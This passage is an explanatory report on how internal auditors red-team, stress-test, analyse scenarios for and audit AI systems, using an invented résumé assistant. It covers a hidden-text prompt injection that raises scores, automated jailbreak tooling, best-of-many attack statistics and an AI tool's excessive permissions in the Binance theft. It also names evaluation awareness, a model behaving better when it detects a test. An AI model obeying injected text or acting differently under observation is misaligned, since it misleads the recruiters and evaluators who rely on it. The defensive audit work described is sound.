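# Red-teaming, stress testing, scenario analysis and compliance audits inside AI organisations: what each finds and what each misses

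## What is an internal audit of an AI system, and how do the four practices differ?

In an internal audit, an organisation's employees or outsiders it hires examine its systems and controls. These auditors are independent of those they examine and report to the board of directors. The discipline dates from the 1930s, and internal auditors are now standard in listed companies, banks and public bodies. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent addition to their work. Loupe (2026) reported in *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans.

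Auditors look for vulnerabilities in an AI system, which are properties of the system, or of the way people use it, that can lead to harm. Organisations search for them mainly by attacking the system (red-teaming), feeding it extreme inputs (stress testing), thinking through how people might use it (scenario analysis) and checking it against written requirements (compliance auditing).

### Who audits, and for whom

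Internal audit exists because boards know less than the managers they oversee. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Internal auditors give the board another source. In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit reports how far the board should trust that estimate, such as whether the method behind it is flawed. Auditors call what they provide "assurance", which Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) define in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective.

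The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, assigns these jobs in its Three Lines Model. The IIA published the current version in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) summarises the three lines in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*. Managers and operational staff form the first line and own the risks of what they run. Risk specialists form the second line and advise, monitor and challenge the managers. Internal audit is the third line and makes no management decisions.

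An engineer who tests a chatbot before release is therefore doing first-line work, however thorough the tests are. Schuett notes that the people who develop a model often also evaluate it, at least during training, and have strong incentives to ship quickly. They may unintentionally play down a worrying result. Some developers hand the final evaluations to a separate team, which uses prompts the development team has never seen. This partly solves the problem, but the separate team counts as internal audit only if it answers to the board.

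European policy makes the same distinction. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, lists four responsibilities that a signatory should allocate: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it and giving assurance about it. The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The code names a head of internal audit as one suitable person to give the board assurance. However, the IIA describes internal audit as a leading practice that not every organisation has to adopt.

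Outside auditors are more independent than internal ones but have less access. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) notes that they can often only send inputs to a finished model and read the outputs. Companies tend to keep training data and intermediate versions of a model as trade secrets, and external audits tend to come after launch, when the system may already have hurt someone. Internal auditors can see this material before launch, but they share an interest with the organisation they audit. How independent they remain depends on how the company sets up the audit function.

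An audit can be internal even if outsiders carry it out. Gomez and colleagues describe internal audit functions that use only employees, that bring in outside specialists for particular jobs, or that are staffed entirely by an outside firm. In each case the work belongs to the company's own audit programme. Readers can learn little about these arrangements from the bare claim that a system "has been audited". Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, found AI audits so poorly defined that such claims are hard to verify, whoever the auditor was.

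Red-teaming and stress testing are usually the developers' job. An internal auditor can run new tests, repeat the developers' tests to see whether the results hold, or only assess whether the developers' testing was adequate. Schuett gives examples of the first and third approaches. Auditors with enough technical skill could test a model for deceptive behaviour themselves, or they could commission an outside red team to attack the company's security. They could also examine how the developers decide which evaluations to run, and sit in on the developers' discussions of the results.

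### The framework of Raji and colleagues

The usual starting point for internal audits of AI is the 2020 framework by Raji and colleagues, nine researchers, eight of whom worked at Google. To catch harms before launch, they designed a five-stage audit that borrows from aerospace, medical devices and finance, where auditors use records to trace a product's entire development.

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, which principles it has to meet and whom it might harm.
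2. Mapping: they chart who built which part, and begin a ranked list of the ways in which the product could foreseeably fail.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that the developers should have produced, such as descriptions of the training data and of the model's intended uses, and note what is missing.
4. Testing: they try the system out, guided by the ranked list of failures.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage, agree a plan of repairs with the engineers and write the audit report.

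The paper works through audits of two invented products. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. In the mapping stage, the auditors realise that this seemingly harmless product will fail people with autism and people from cultures with different smiling habits. In the testing stage, they feed it images designed to confuse it. The other product is a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A wrong answer can break up a family or leave a child in danger, and the audit may end with the company cancelling the project.

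All four practices fit somewhere in these stages. The list of foreseeable failures is close to scenario analysis, the document check is close to a compliance audit, and the testing stage can include both red-teaming and stress tests. Raji and colleagues ask for a dedicated team of employees who present their findings to the company's leadership and product teams, but they do not require the team to report to the board. Schuett therefore treats their paper as being about audits that happen to take place in-house, and keeps "internal audit" for the function that serves the board. Schuett's stricter sense applies here.

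### Telling the four practices apart

Three questions separate the practices: what do the examiners sample, what counts as a finding, and who chooses the cases?

| Practice | What the examiners sample | What counts as a finding | Who chooses the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Attacks, and the mistakes of careless users | An attempt that makes the system misbehave | The red team, often changing its approach in the light of the last attempt |
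| Stress test | Extreme, damaged or unfamiliar inputs and conditions | A breakdown, or performance below an acceptable level | The designers of the test, before it starts |
| Scenario analysis | Situations in which people might use or misuse the system | A believable route from a use to a harm, even if it has never happened | The participants, from their own knowledge and from past incidents |
| Compliance audit | Written requirements | A requirement that the organisation fails to meet, or cannot show that it meets | Whoever wrote the law, standard or policy; the auditor selects which records to inspect |

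Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, by people or programs acting as adversaries or careless users. A stress test examines how the system behaves under extreme, damaged or unfamiliar inputs or conditions that the testers chose in advance. Scenario analysis means working out how people might use or misuse a system in a given situation and what harm could follow. A company can do it before writing any code. A compliance audit checks a system, its records and its controls against written requirements, such as a law, a standard or a company policy.

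Who chooses the cases matters more than it may seem to. A red team that finds a weak spot can keep probing it, so two teams given the same system may get quite different results. A stress test uses a fixed set of cases, so the testers can run the same set on next month's version and compare. In a compliance audit, legislators or policy writers made the important choices, possibly years earlier and with other systems in mind.

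Practitioners use all these labels loosely, especially "red-teaming". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces represented the enemy. The term later came to mean any organised effort to challenge a plan's assumptions and explore hypothetical failures, and Majumdar and colleagues want AI companies to return to that broad sense. Most of the work they describe, such as asking at the outset whether a project needs AI at all or how people might come to rely on it too much, would count as scenario analysis in this report. They also report that the field hasn't agreed on what AI red-teaming covers or how to assess it.

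Other labels are used just as loosely. Raji and colleagues use "adversarial testing" for both imitating a hostile actor, which is red-teaming, and pushing a system into rare and unstable conditions, which is nearer to stress testing. Anthropic, an AI developer, has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team, which Schuett cites as a model for auditors who want to test for deceptive tendencies, though much of such work would be red-teaming by the definitions above. "Audit" also has a narrower meaning in software engineering. A standard that Raji and colleagues quote defines it as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, plans and the like, which is a compliance audit and only one of the things an internal auditor may do.

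This report labels each practice by what the testers do, whatever their team is called. In the photo booth example, a tester who invents a grimace to fool the smile detector, sees it fail and tries another is red-teaming. If the grimace comes from a list of unusual expressions that the testers drew up beforehand, trying it is part of a stress test. Some rules treat these activities as separate steps. Under the EU code, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies first write scenarios of how each risk could occur and then evaluate their models by methods that include red-teaming.

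### Coverage and blind spots

Coverage is the share of the relevant attacks, inputs, uses or requirements that a practice has examined. In a compliance audit, it can be a simple percentage. An auditor who checks 45 of 60 requirements has covered 75% of them. In red-teaming, nobody can count all the possible attacks, so a report of 2,000 attempts doesn't show what share of them the team has covered.

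More work can fill the gaps that low coverage leaves. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing of AI systems is only in English. A red team that hires speakers of Thai and Swahili can extend its attacks to those languages without changing its method.

A blind spot is a kind of failure that a practice would miss even if people carried it out carefully and as designed. Gomez and colleagues give examples in their comparison of audits of different parts of an AI company. Auditors who examine a company's monitoring can establish whether staff would notice a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Auditors who examine governance read policies and interview decision-makers, and they can find everything in order while the technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which suffered a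 data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Finding that out required inspecting the servers, because a closer reading of the registers would not have revealed it.

One way to tell a blind spot from a gap caused by too little effort is to ask whether the same people, using the same method, would find the failure if they had ten times as long. If they probably would, the gap came from too little effort. If they would still miss it, it is a blind spot, and the organisation needs a different method. Blind spots don't show up in a coverage figure, since an auditor can check all 60 requirements and miss every failure that none of them mentions.

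### An invented example: the résumé assistant

Suppose a company uses an assistant built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The assistant reads the résumés of job applicants, gives each a score and drafts a reply. Recruiters see the scores and usually start with the highest. The system has six flaws:

- (a) Hidden text in a résumé raises its score. An applicant can add a line of white type on a white page, which a recruiter will not see but the model reads.
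- (b) Scores collapse on scanned résumés and on very long ones, whatever the applicant's merits.
- (c) Managers have begun to use the scores to choose whom to dismiss, although the company bought the assistant for hiring.
- (d) The yearly bias audit, which compares how different groups of applicants fare, has lapsed, and the company does not keep logs of what the assistant did.
- (e) About one ordinary résumé in 50,000 gets an absurd score, with nothing odd in the document to explain it. A company that receives 200,000 résumés a year would misjudge about four people in this way.
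- (f) The assistant behaves better when an input looks like a test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness.

Some of these flaws are in the model, but (c) is in what managers do with its output and (d) is in the company's record-keeping. No single practice would find all six. Neither the auditors nor the board knows about any of them when the audit begins.

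## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

One successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists, and engineers can repeat the attack after a fix to see whether it still works. Many red teams also report how often their attacks succeed, but those rates are harder to interpret, and people often draw unsupported conclusions from them.

### The steps of an exercise

An exercise starts with a threat model, which states who might attack the system and with what aims, knowledge and resources. For the résumé assistant, an obvious attacker is an applicant who wants an interview. Applicants can upload a file, probably once per vacancy, but they can't see their scores or the company's instructions to the model. A recruiter who wants a friend hired can see the scores and has more ways to interfere. Majumdar and colleagues report that most AI experts overlook such insiders.

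Cybersecurity teams also agree on "rules of engagement" with the system's owner before they start testing. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI red teams do the same.

The team then chooses whether to send text straight to the language model or upload files to the whole product, as an applicant would. The product's converter extracts the text from each file and discards the formatting, so a line of white type reaches the model as ordinary text. Testers who worked on the model alone would type that line in themselves. They might learn that the model follows instructions it finds in a résumé, but they would have to attack the product to find the rest of flaw (a), which is that an applicant can hide such instructions from a recruiter.

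Suppose testers add a hidden line to a résumé and compare its score with that of the original. The first few wordings change the score little. Then one works, and they add it to 40 different résumés.

The team now needs a judge, which is what researchers call the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Here the judge is a simple rule that counts an attack as a success if the score rises by at least ten points out of 100, which would usually move an applicant onto the recruiter's first page. Of the 40 attacks, 26 succeed by this rule. But the assistant's scores vary a little from one reading to the next, so the team also uploads the 40 original résumés a second time. Two of them gain ten points without an attack, which gives a rough idea of how often the rule wrongly counts a success.

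After red-teaming, Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused new problems. They argue that red-teaming is only a performance without these steps. The check for new problems is easy to skip. For example, the engineers might replace the converter with a program that photographs each page and reads the text from the picture, so that the model receives only text that a recruiter can see. All 40 attacks then fail, but every résumé now takes the same route as a scanned one, and the assistant's scores collapse on scanned résumés (flaw (b)). If the team retests only the 40 attacks, it will approve a repair that has broken the product for everyone, so it also has to upload some ordinary résumés.

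Some weaknesses cannot be fully repaired. Sinha and colleagues give the example of images altered slightly to fool a classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress in defending against them. In such cases Sinha and colleagues recommend layers of protection around the model, so that the system does not depend on the model being secure. Repairs to language models have also proved incomplete. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Phi-3 models remained vulnerable to new techniques after the company put them through repeated rounds of attack and repair.

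### Failures that someone has to look for

Few ordinary résumés contain hidden text, so the company could score thousands of them without running into flaw (a). An applicant who badly wants the job might find it in an evening. Red-teaming is well suited to finding this kind of failure because the testers search as purposefully as an attacker would.

Red-teaming also suits failures that need several steps. In flaw (a), the converter correctly extracts all the text, the model reads all of it, the product sorts applicants by score, and recruiters sensibly start at the top. An engineer who tested each part separately might find little wrong with any of them. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that components can be safe individually but unsafe together. A system can also be secure despite having insecure parts, if the right controls surround them.

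Red teams adapt as they go, so they can also discover attacks that nobody has listed. They don't need statistics for this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that much red-teaming serves as an "existence proof". It produces examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that no one had thought to worry about, and a single example can be enough to justify a repair.

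The other flaws in the résumé assistant are harder for a red team to find. When managers use the scores to choose whom to dismiss (c), they give the assistant normal résumés and it returns normal scores, so no attack on it would reveal the problem. An attack would not reveal the lapsed bias audit (d) either, because the lapse is not a behaviour of the system. The team might discover the missing logs by luck, if it asks the engineers whether they noticed the attack and they have no records to check.

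A red team making a few thousand attempts would probably miss the absurd score given to one ordinary résumé in 50,000 (e), and estimating how often unseen failures occur requires other methods. Evaluation awareness (f) could distort the whole exercise, since the assistant may behave well while the red team is watching.

### People and programs as attackers

Testers can attack by hand or with a program. A typical attacking program takes a goal, sends the target a request, has another program score the response and uses the score to revise the request. It can repeat this far more times than a person could.

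Dreadnode, where Dheekonda and colleagues work, has built an AI agent that runs most of a red-teaming exercise. The tester describes a goal in plain language. The agent then chooses from more than 45 kinds of attack, 450 ways of altering a request and 130 ways of scoring the result, and writes up what it finds. Dheekonda and colleagues say this cuts the work from weeks to hours. The estimate comes from the tool's makers, but their explanation is believable. They say testers using older tools spent more time writing and connecting code than running attacks.

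Automated red-teaming can produce many attempts with little effort, but they aren't necessarily varied. A program can put the same request in a hundred languages, which is useful because safety training is weakest in the less common ones. But it works from a catalogue of techniques, and a person still sets its goals and so decides which harms it looks for. Majumdar and colleagues note that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. For example, someone who has applied for 50 jobs may think of a trick that researchers would consider too simple to publish.

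Human teams also have gaps. Majumdar and colleagues report that most employees who do red-teaming know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics. A team made up only of engineers may produce variations of the same idea. Reading harmful material for long periods can also distress testers and make them less productive. Software can reduce this exposure, but people still have to read some of the output.

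Of the automated steps in red-teaming, judging needs the most checking. A person can read 50 responses carefully but not 50,000, so large exercises use programs as judges. Some of these only look for particular words, and others are language models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which common judges counted a model's made-up answers as successful attacks. In another case, a judge flagged responses that contained only the special markers that models use internally. Human judges also make mistakes, and they disagree about questions such as whether a joke is a stereotype.

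It therefore makes sense to let programs do most of the attacking and the first sorting, while people choose the goals and check a sample of the judgements. That sample should include attacks that the program scored as failures, because reviewers who look only at reported successes will catch false alarms but not the successful attacks that the program missed.

Attackers adapt to defences, so testers must be free to adapt too. A team that only reruns a fixed set of known attacks, whether people or programs carry them out, will tend to understate what a determined attacker could do.

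### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the fraction of attempted attacks that the judge counted as successful:

attack success rate = attacks judged successful ÷ attacks attempted

In the résumé exercise, the rate was 26 out of 40, or 65%. Companies and researchers use these rates to claim that a fix has worked, that one model is safer than another, or that a new attack method beats an old one.

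Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, argue that the rates often cannot support such claims. They compare red-teaming with a medical trial. It would be a mistake to compare the share of patients who survive two years on a new drug with the share who survive three years on the old one, even if the trial is large and the figures are accurate, because the two shares estimate different things. The researchers therefore ask that two success rates estimate comparable quantities, which they call conceptual coherence, and that each rate measure its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. To make this possible, testers should say exactly what counts as a success, what range of harmful requests they are interested in, and under what conditions the attacker works.

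The number of tries is one of those conditions, and it can change the result enormously. Take two methods of attack that are equally good. On any single try, each has a 5% chance of getting a model to comply with a harmful request. The testers try method A once on each of 100 requests. They try method B 50 times on each, and count a request as a success if any of the tries works. Method A succeeds on about 5 requests. With method B, the chance that all 50 tries fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so it succeeds on about 92. If each try works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

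1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The testers would report rates of 5% and 92% for two methods that are equally effective on each try. Both figures would be called an "attack success rate", but the figure for method B is the share of requests on which an attack eventually succeeded, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded.

Published comparisons contain the same mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examine one by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. They had taken one response per request for the rival, but for their own method they had collected 392 per request and used a scoring program to pick the most promising. Over 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Huang and colleagues' method may be better, but their figures don't establish that.

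To find out how much repetition could explain, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model. They used the same 100 harmful requests and 49 settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries climbed as the settings became more random.

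The two rates diverged because randomness spread the successes over more requests. For example, if 20 requests out of 100 always work and the other 80 never do, the rate is 20% whether the tester tries each request once or 49 times. If every request works 20% of the time, trying each once still gives a rate of about 20%, but trying each 49 times gives almost 100%.

In a separate run without any special attack method, Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its output set to be very random. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had tested 17 purpose-built methods on the same model, also with about 50 tries each. The best reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The comparison is only rough, as Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge, because the two studies used different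 judges. The percentages also may not carry over to newer models. Still, anyone who claims that a new attack is effective over many tries should first show that it beats repeating the plain request.

Testers should allow as many tries as the attacker in the threat model would have. Someone using a chatbot at home can ask 50 times, so a test that allows only one try would understate the danger. For a job applicant who can upload one résumé per vacancy and never sees the score, a test that allows many tries could overstate it.

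Attack success rates can also mislead when the tries match, because some of the "harmful" requests in published collections are harmless, and answering them still counts as a successful attack. The 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote include one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten of the 160 concern political activities, and Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for that group on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten against OpenAI's policy, they found that answering one would clearly break it, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

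Judges' errors add another distortion. Let *a* be the true share of attacks that succeed, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If the judge's error rates are the same from one attack to the next, the rate that testers can expect to report is

(*t* × *a*) + (*f* × (1 − *a*))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of successful attacks but also counts 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it recognises 76% and miscounts 16%. The expected measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, so the second system looks considerably safer, although the only difference is in how the judge errs. Researchers have found a similar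 problem in practice. Their judges often mistook a safe response typical of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Testers can correct for such errors if they know how large they are. Rearranging the formula gives *a* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*). In the résumé exercise, two of the 40 unaltered résumés gained ten points by chance, so *f* is about 5%. If the rule recognises every real success (*t* = 1), the corrected rate is (0.65 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 63%. The correction is small here, but it could be much larger when a language model judges free text, and someone would have to check a sample of responses by hand to estimate *t* and *f* for each system.

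An internal auditor who receives a success rate should ask how many tries each request got, whether the requests were actually harmful, and how often the judge was wrong about this system's responses. To answer, the red team will need a record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that these problems often can't be corrected afterwards without detailed logs, and found that many published studies don't define their rates clearly.

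### Who does the testing

A company's own testers tend to resemble one another, and their employer usually decides which harms they look for. The testers may also know too much about the system to approach it as a user would. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) proposes public red-teaming as a remedy and describes three exercises from late 2024.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted the first exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give dangerous advice about food, a travel adviser invent facts and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference, where two teams attacked office software from four suppliers. These testers also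 had to say whether NIST's list of AI risks had helped them. In the third exercise, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority looked for cultural bias across nine countries and languages, which an English-speaking team in one office could hardly have done.

Public exercises do more to address the problem of similar testers than the problem of who defines harm. Volunteers in the first exercise worked on scenarios NIST had written, and those in the second used six categories from an existing list of risks. Kennedy and colleagues don't report how many failures the public found that in-house teams had missed, so the case for a broader pool of testers rests mostly on plausibility. A company with a résumé assistant might not want to open it to the public, but it could invite people with long career gaps, foreign qualifications or unusual names to try it, and ask them what they would count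 as unfair treatment before showing them its own list.

### Testing the model or the whole system

Majumdar and colleagues mainly criticise AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the software, people and organisation around it. They propose that testers still attack the model but also examine the whole system at seven stages of its life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the design stage, for example, testers would ask how components might interact in unexpected ways, how someone could tamper with the data passing between them, and whether the planned monitoring would work.

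Sinha and colleagues report on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on red-teaming in cybersecurity. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported scanning the wider system for weaknesses. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. A product that combines a model with ordinary software could therefore go through both kinds of test without anyone examining how the model and the software interact.

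Testing the model is an efficient place for developers to start, because they cannot test all of the thousands of products it may end up in, and any weakness in the model may reappear in each one. But this becomes a problem when the companies that build those products rely on the developer's tests instead of running their own. Kennedy and colleagues warn that some of these companies simply trust that the underlying model is safe enough. In the résumé example, the model's developer could not have known that the company's converter would make white text readable.

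Sinha and colleagues propose merging AI red-teaming with cybersecurity red-teaming, which has decades of experience with whole systems. They also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own red teams and vulnerability-reporting centres, and that cybersecurity rules would hold back a fast-changing field. They reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether the weakness is in the AI or in the software. This argument is convincing for attacks but less so for harms that involve no attacker, such as a chatbot that worsens a user's depression. For these harms, Sinha and colleagues themselves advise security teams to bring in psychologists and other specialists.

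### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. The company's first statement, Binance's *Security Incident Update*, appeared the next day and suggested that the hackers had got in through an engineer's laptop. A longer report followed on 3 November. As AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarise it, the preparations took nearly five months:

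- **June:** An engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets, which store and trade cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. By then the hackers had learned what he did and who his colleagues were.
- **September:** Another engineer, who was looking for a new job, had several interviews with a company that did not exist. He then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
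- **20 October:** Using this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools, the hackers took control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** With stolen credentials, they ran a malicious script against the service that signs wallet transactions. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and went on stealing for nearly four hours.

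Binance has not publicly explained how the hackers used the AI tool. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* says that the company is withholding some technical details so that others can't use them to plan attacks. But its co-chief executive, He Yi, said on 28 November that Binance had loosened some employees' permissions during its push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that she linked the theft to overly broad access rights granted when Binance introduced its AI tools, though investigators had not yet settled the technical cause.

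If that explanation is right, a test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem. Testers could have checked whether the model refused to write malicious code, or whether it followed instructions hidden in a document. Neither test would have shown which of Binance's systems the tool could reach, because that depends on permissions outside the model. The hackers' requests may not have looked suspicious, because they came from a real engineer's computer and engineers have legitimate reasons to ask for access.

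A red team testing the whole system could have assumed that an attacker already controlled one engineer's laptop, then tried to reach the wallets using every tool on it, including the AI tool. It would have had a fair chance of finding excessive permissions without having to foresee the fake job interview. If it had also tested Binance's response, it might have found another weakness. AsiaOne reports that suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, and that Binance had to devise new procedures for revoking the hackers' authorisations during the theft.

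Even allowing for hindsight, an attacker in control of an employee's computer is an obvious starting point for a red team to include. Security experts had been warning about fake job interviews for years, and Binance had already lost control of one engineer's computer in June. A red team does have to choose among many possible starting points, and Binance said it had stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026.

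Binance has since widened its testing. It sent staff simulated phishing messages, and seven employees failed the test, InternetUA reports. It has also hired three outside security firms, including Google's Mandiant, to review its procedures (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

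## What does stress testing find, and what does it miss?

Stress testers fix their cases in advance, unlike a red team, so they can measure how much strain a system withstands and whether an update has weakened it. They miss failures under kinds of strain they didn't think to apply.

### From a claim to a breaking point

Testers first specify a system, the conditions it will face and the behaviour it has to maintain. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, call this a robustness claim. A usable claim might be that an image classifier stays at least 90% accurate on photographs with a given amount of random noise, whereas "this image classifier is robust" is too vague to test.

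The testers then choose a stressor, which is anything that makes the system's task harder, and raise its severity in steps. At each step they compare the system's performance with its performance under normal conditions. The breaking point is the severity at which performance falls below the acceptable level.

Suppose testers suspect that the résumé assistant handles long documents badly. They lengthen 200 ordinary résumés with course descriptions and details of old jobs, which should barely affect the scores. They decide the assistant fails if more than 10% of the résumés lose ten points or more out of 100. Like the red team, they also upload the unaltered résumés a second time, and ten of them, or 5%, lose that much by chance.

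| Length of résumé | Share losing ten points or more | One block is about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 pages (unaltered) | 5% | █ |
| 4 pages | 5% | █ |
| 6 pages | 6% | █ |
| 8 pages | 9% | ██ |
| 10 pages | 38% | ████████ |
| 12 pages | 71% | ██████████████ |

The assistant fails somewhere between eight and ten pages. It would have passed if the testers had stopped at eight, so they need to choose the range of severity as carefully as the stressor. Next they print and scan the original résumés. Even at the mildest setting, with clean, sharp scans, 60% lose at least ten points, so the assistant fails immediately rather than declining gradually.

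The testers have now found flaw (b). They know where the assistant fails, but the engineers still have to work out why. Average performance would have hidden the problem, since most applicants send short résumés as ordinary files. It harms applicants such as academics with long publication lists, or people who have only a paper copy.

### Four kinds of strain

Testers can give a system damaged input, such as a scan, or leave out part of the input, for instance by removing the X-ray from a medical question. The system can sometimes manage with what remains, but when it can't, it should flag the problem instead of guessing.

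A system may also receive intact inputs that differ from those its developers trained or tested it on. This difference is called distribution shift. If the company tested its assistant on applications for office jobs and then starts hiring nurses, the old results may no longer apply. The company could first test the assistant on nurses' résumés.

Other stress tests change the input in ways that should not affect the answer. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 job candidates across 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each one's résumé: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with the jumbled layout that file conversion can produce. A program checked that the qualifications stayed the same. Six small open language models then scored each résumé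 separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates.

Changing the presentation altered 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these changes created or broke a tie rather than putting the other candidate ahead. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but 29.6% of its comparisons still changed. In one model that Chen and Xiao examined more closely, jumbled layout had the largest effect, altering 47.2% of comparisons. Larger commercial models may be more consistent, but flaw (b) is clearly realistic.

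An overload test covers the whole product. On the last day for applications, thousands of résumés may arrive within an hour, and some requests to the model may time out. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists timeouts among the failures that come from an AI system's tools and interfaces. The testers would send more and more résumés at once, and watch both the delay and what happens to any résumé the model never reads. If the product scores that résumé as zero, the applicant could miss out on a job because the server was busy.

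### Borrowing from bank supervision

Bank supervisors have a well-developed vocabulary for choosing stressors. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets their international standards. Its *Stress testing* (2026) describes methods ranging from sensitivity analysis through more complex scenarios to reverse stress testing.

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) gives the example of share prices falling by 10%, 20% and 30%. The test of résumé length works the same way. Such tests are quick and easy to interpret, but real problems usually involve several factors changing at once.

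Banks therefore also test adverse scenarios, which combine conditions that could occur together. The Basel Committee asks for scenarios that are "severe but plausible". A scenario for the résumé assistant might combine a deadline, ten times the usual number of applications, many photographs taken on phones and a model the supplier updated the day before. Bankers call this scenario analysis, but it is a stress test by this report's definitions, because the testers run the system under those conditions.

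A reverse stress test starts with a failure and looks for scenarios that could lead to it. A bank, for example, starts with an outcome such as insolvency. The company might start with a well-qualified applicant whose résumé no recruiter opens. The testers would ask what could give that résumé a low score, then what could stop the model from reading it. They might arrive at scans, password-protected files and timeouts, including some stressors nobody had listed.

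These methods carry over to AI fairly well. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that reverse stress testing matters even more for AI agents, which take actions as well as giving answers, because analysts generally can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity.

A bank's response to a stress test carries over less well to AI agents. A bank can hold more capital to absorb the losses a test predicts. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent, because their harms aren't measured in a common unit and some are irreversible. A reserve fund can't make leaked résumés private again, for example. A company that finds such a danger has to restrict what the system can do or prevent the harmful action altogether.

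### What high scores on medical questions had hidden

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, stress-tested six AI models that had taken medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-VL2. The main questions came from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*, and combined a short text with one or more images. The researchers, at Microsoft, ran five tests that fed into a robustness score:

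1. They removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 *JAMA* questions.
2. They picked out 175 *NEJM* questions that, clinicians agreed, required the image. With five options each, guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them.
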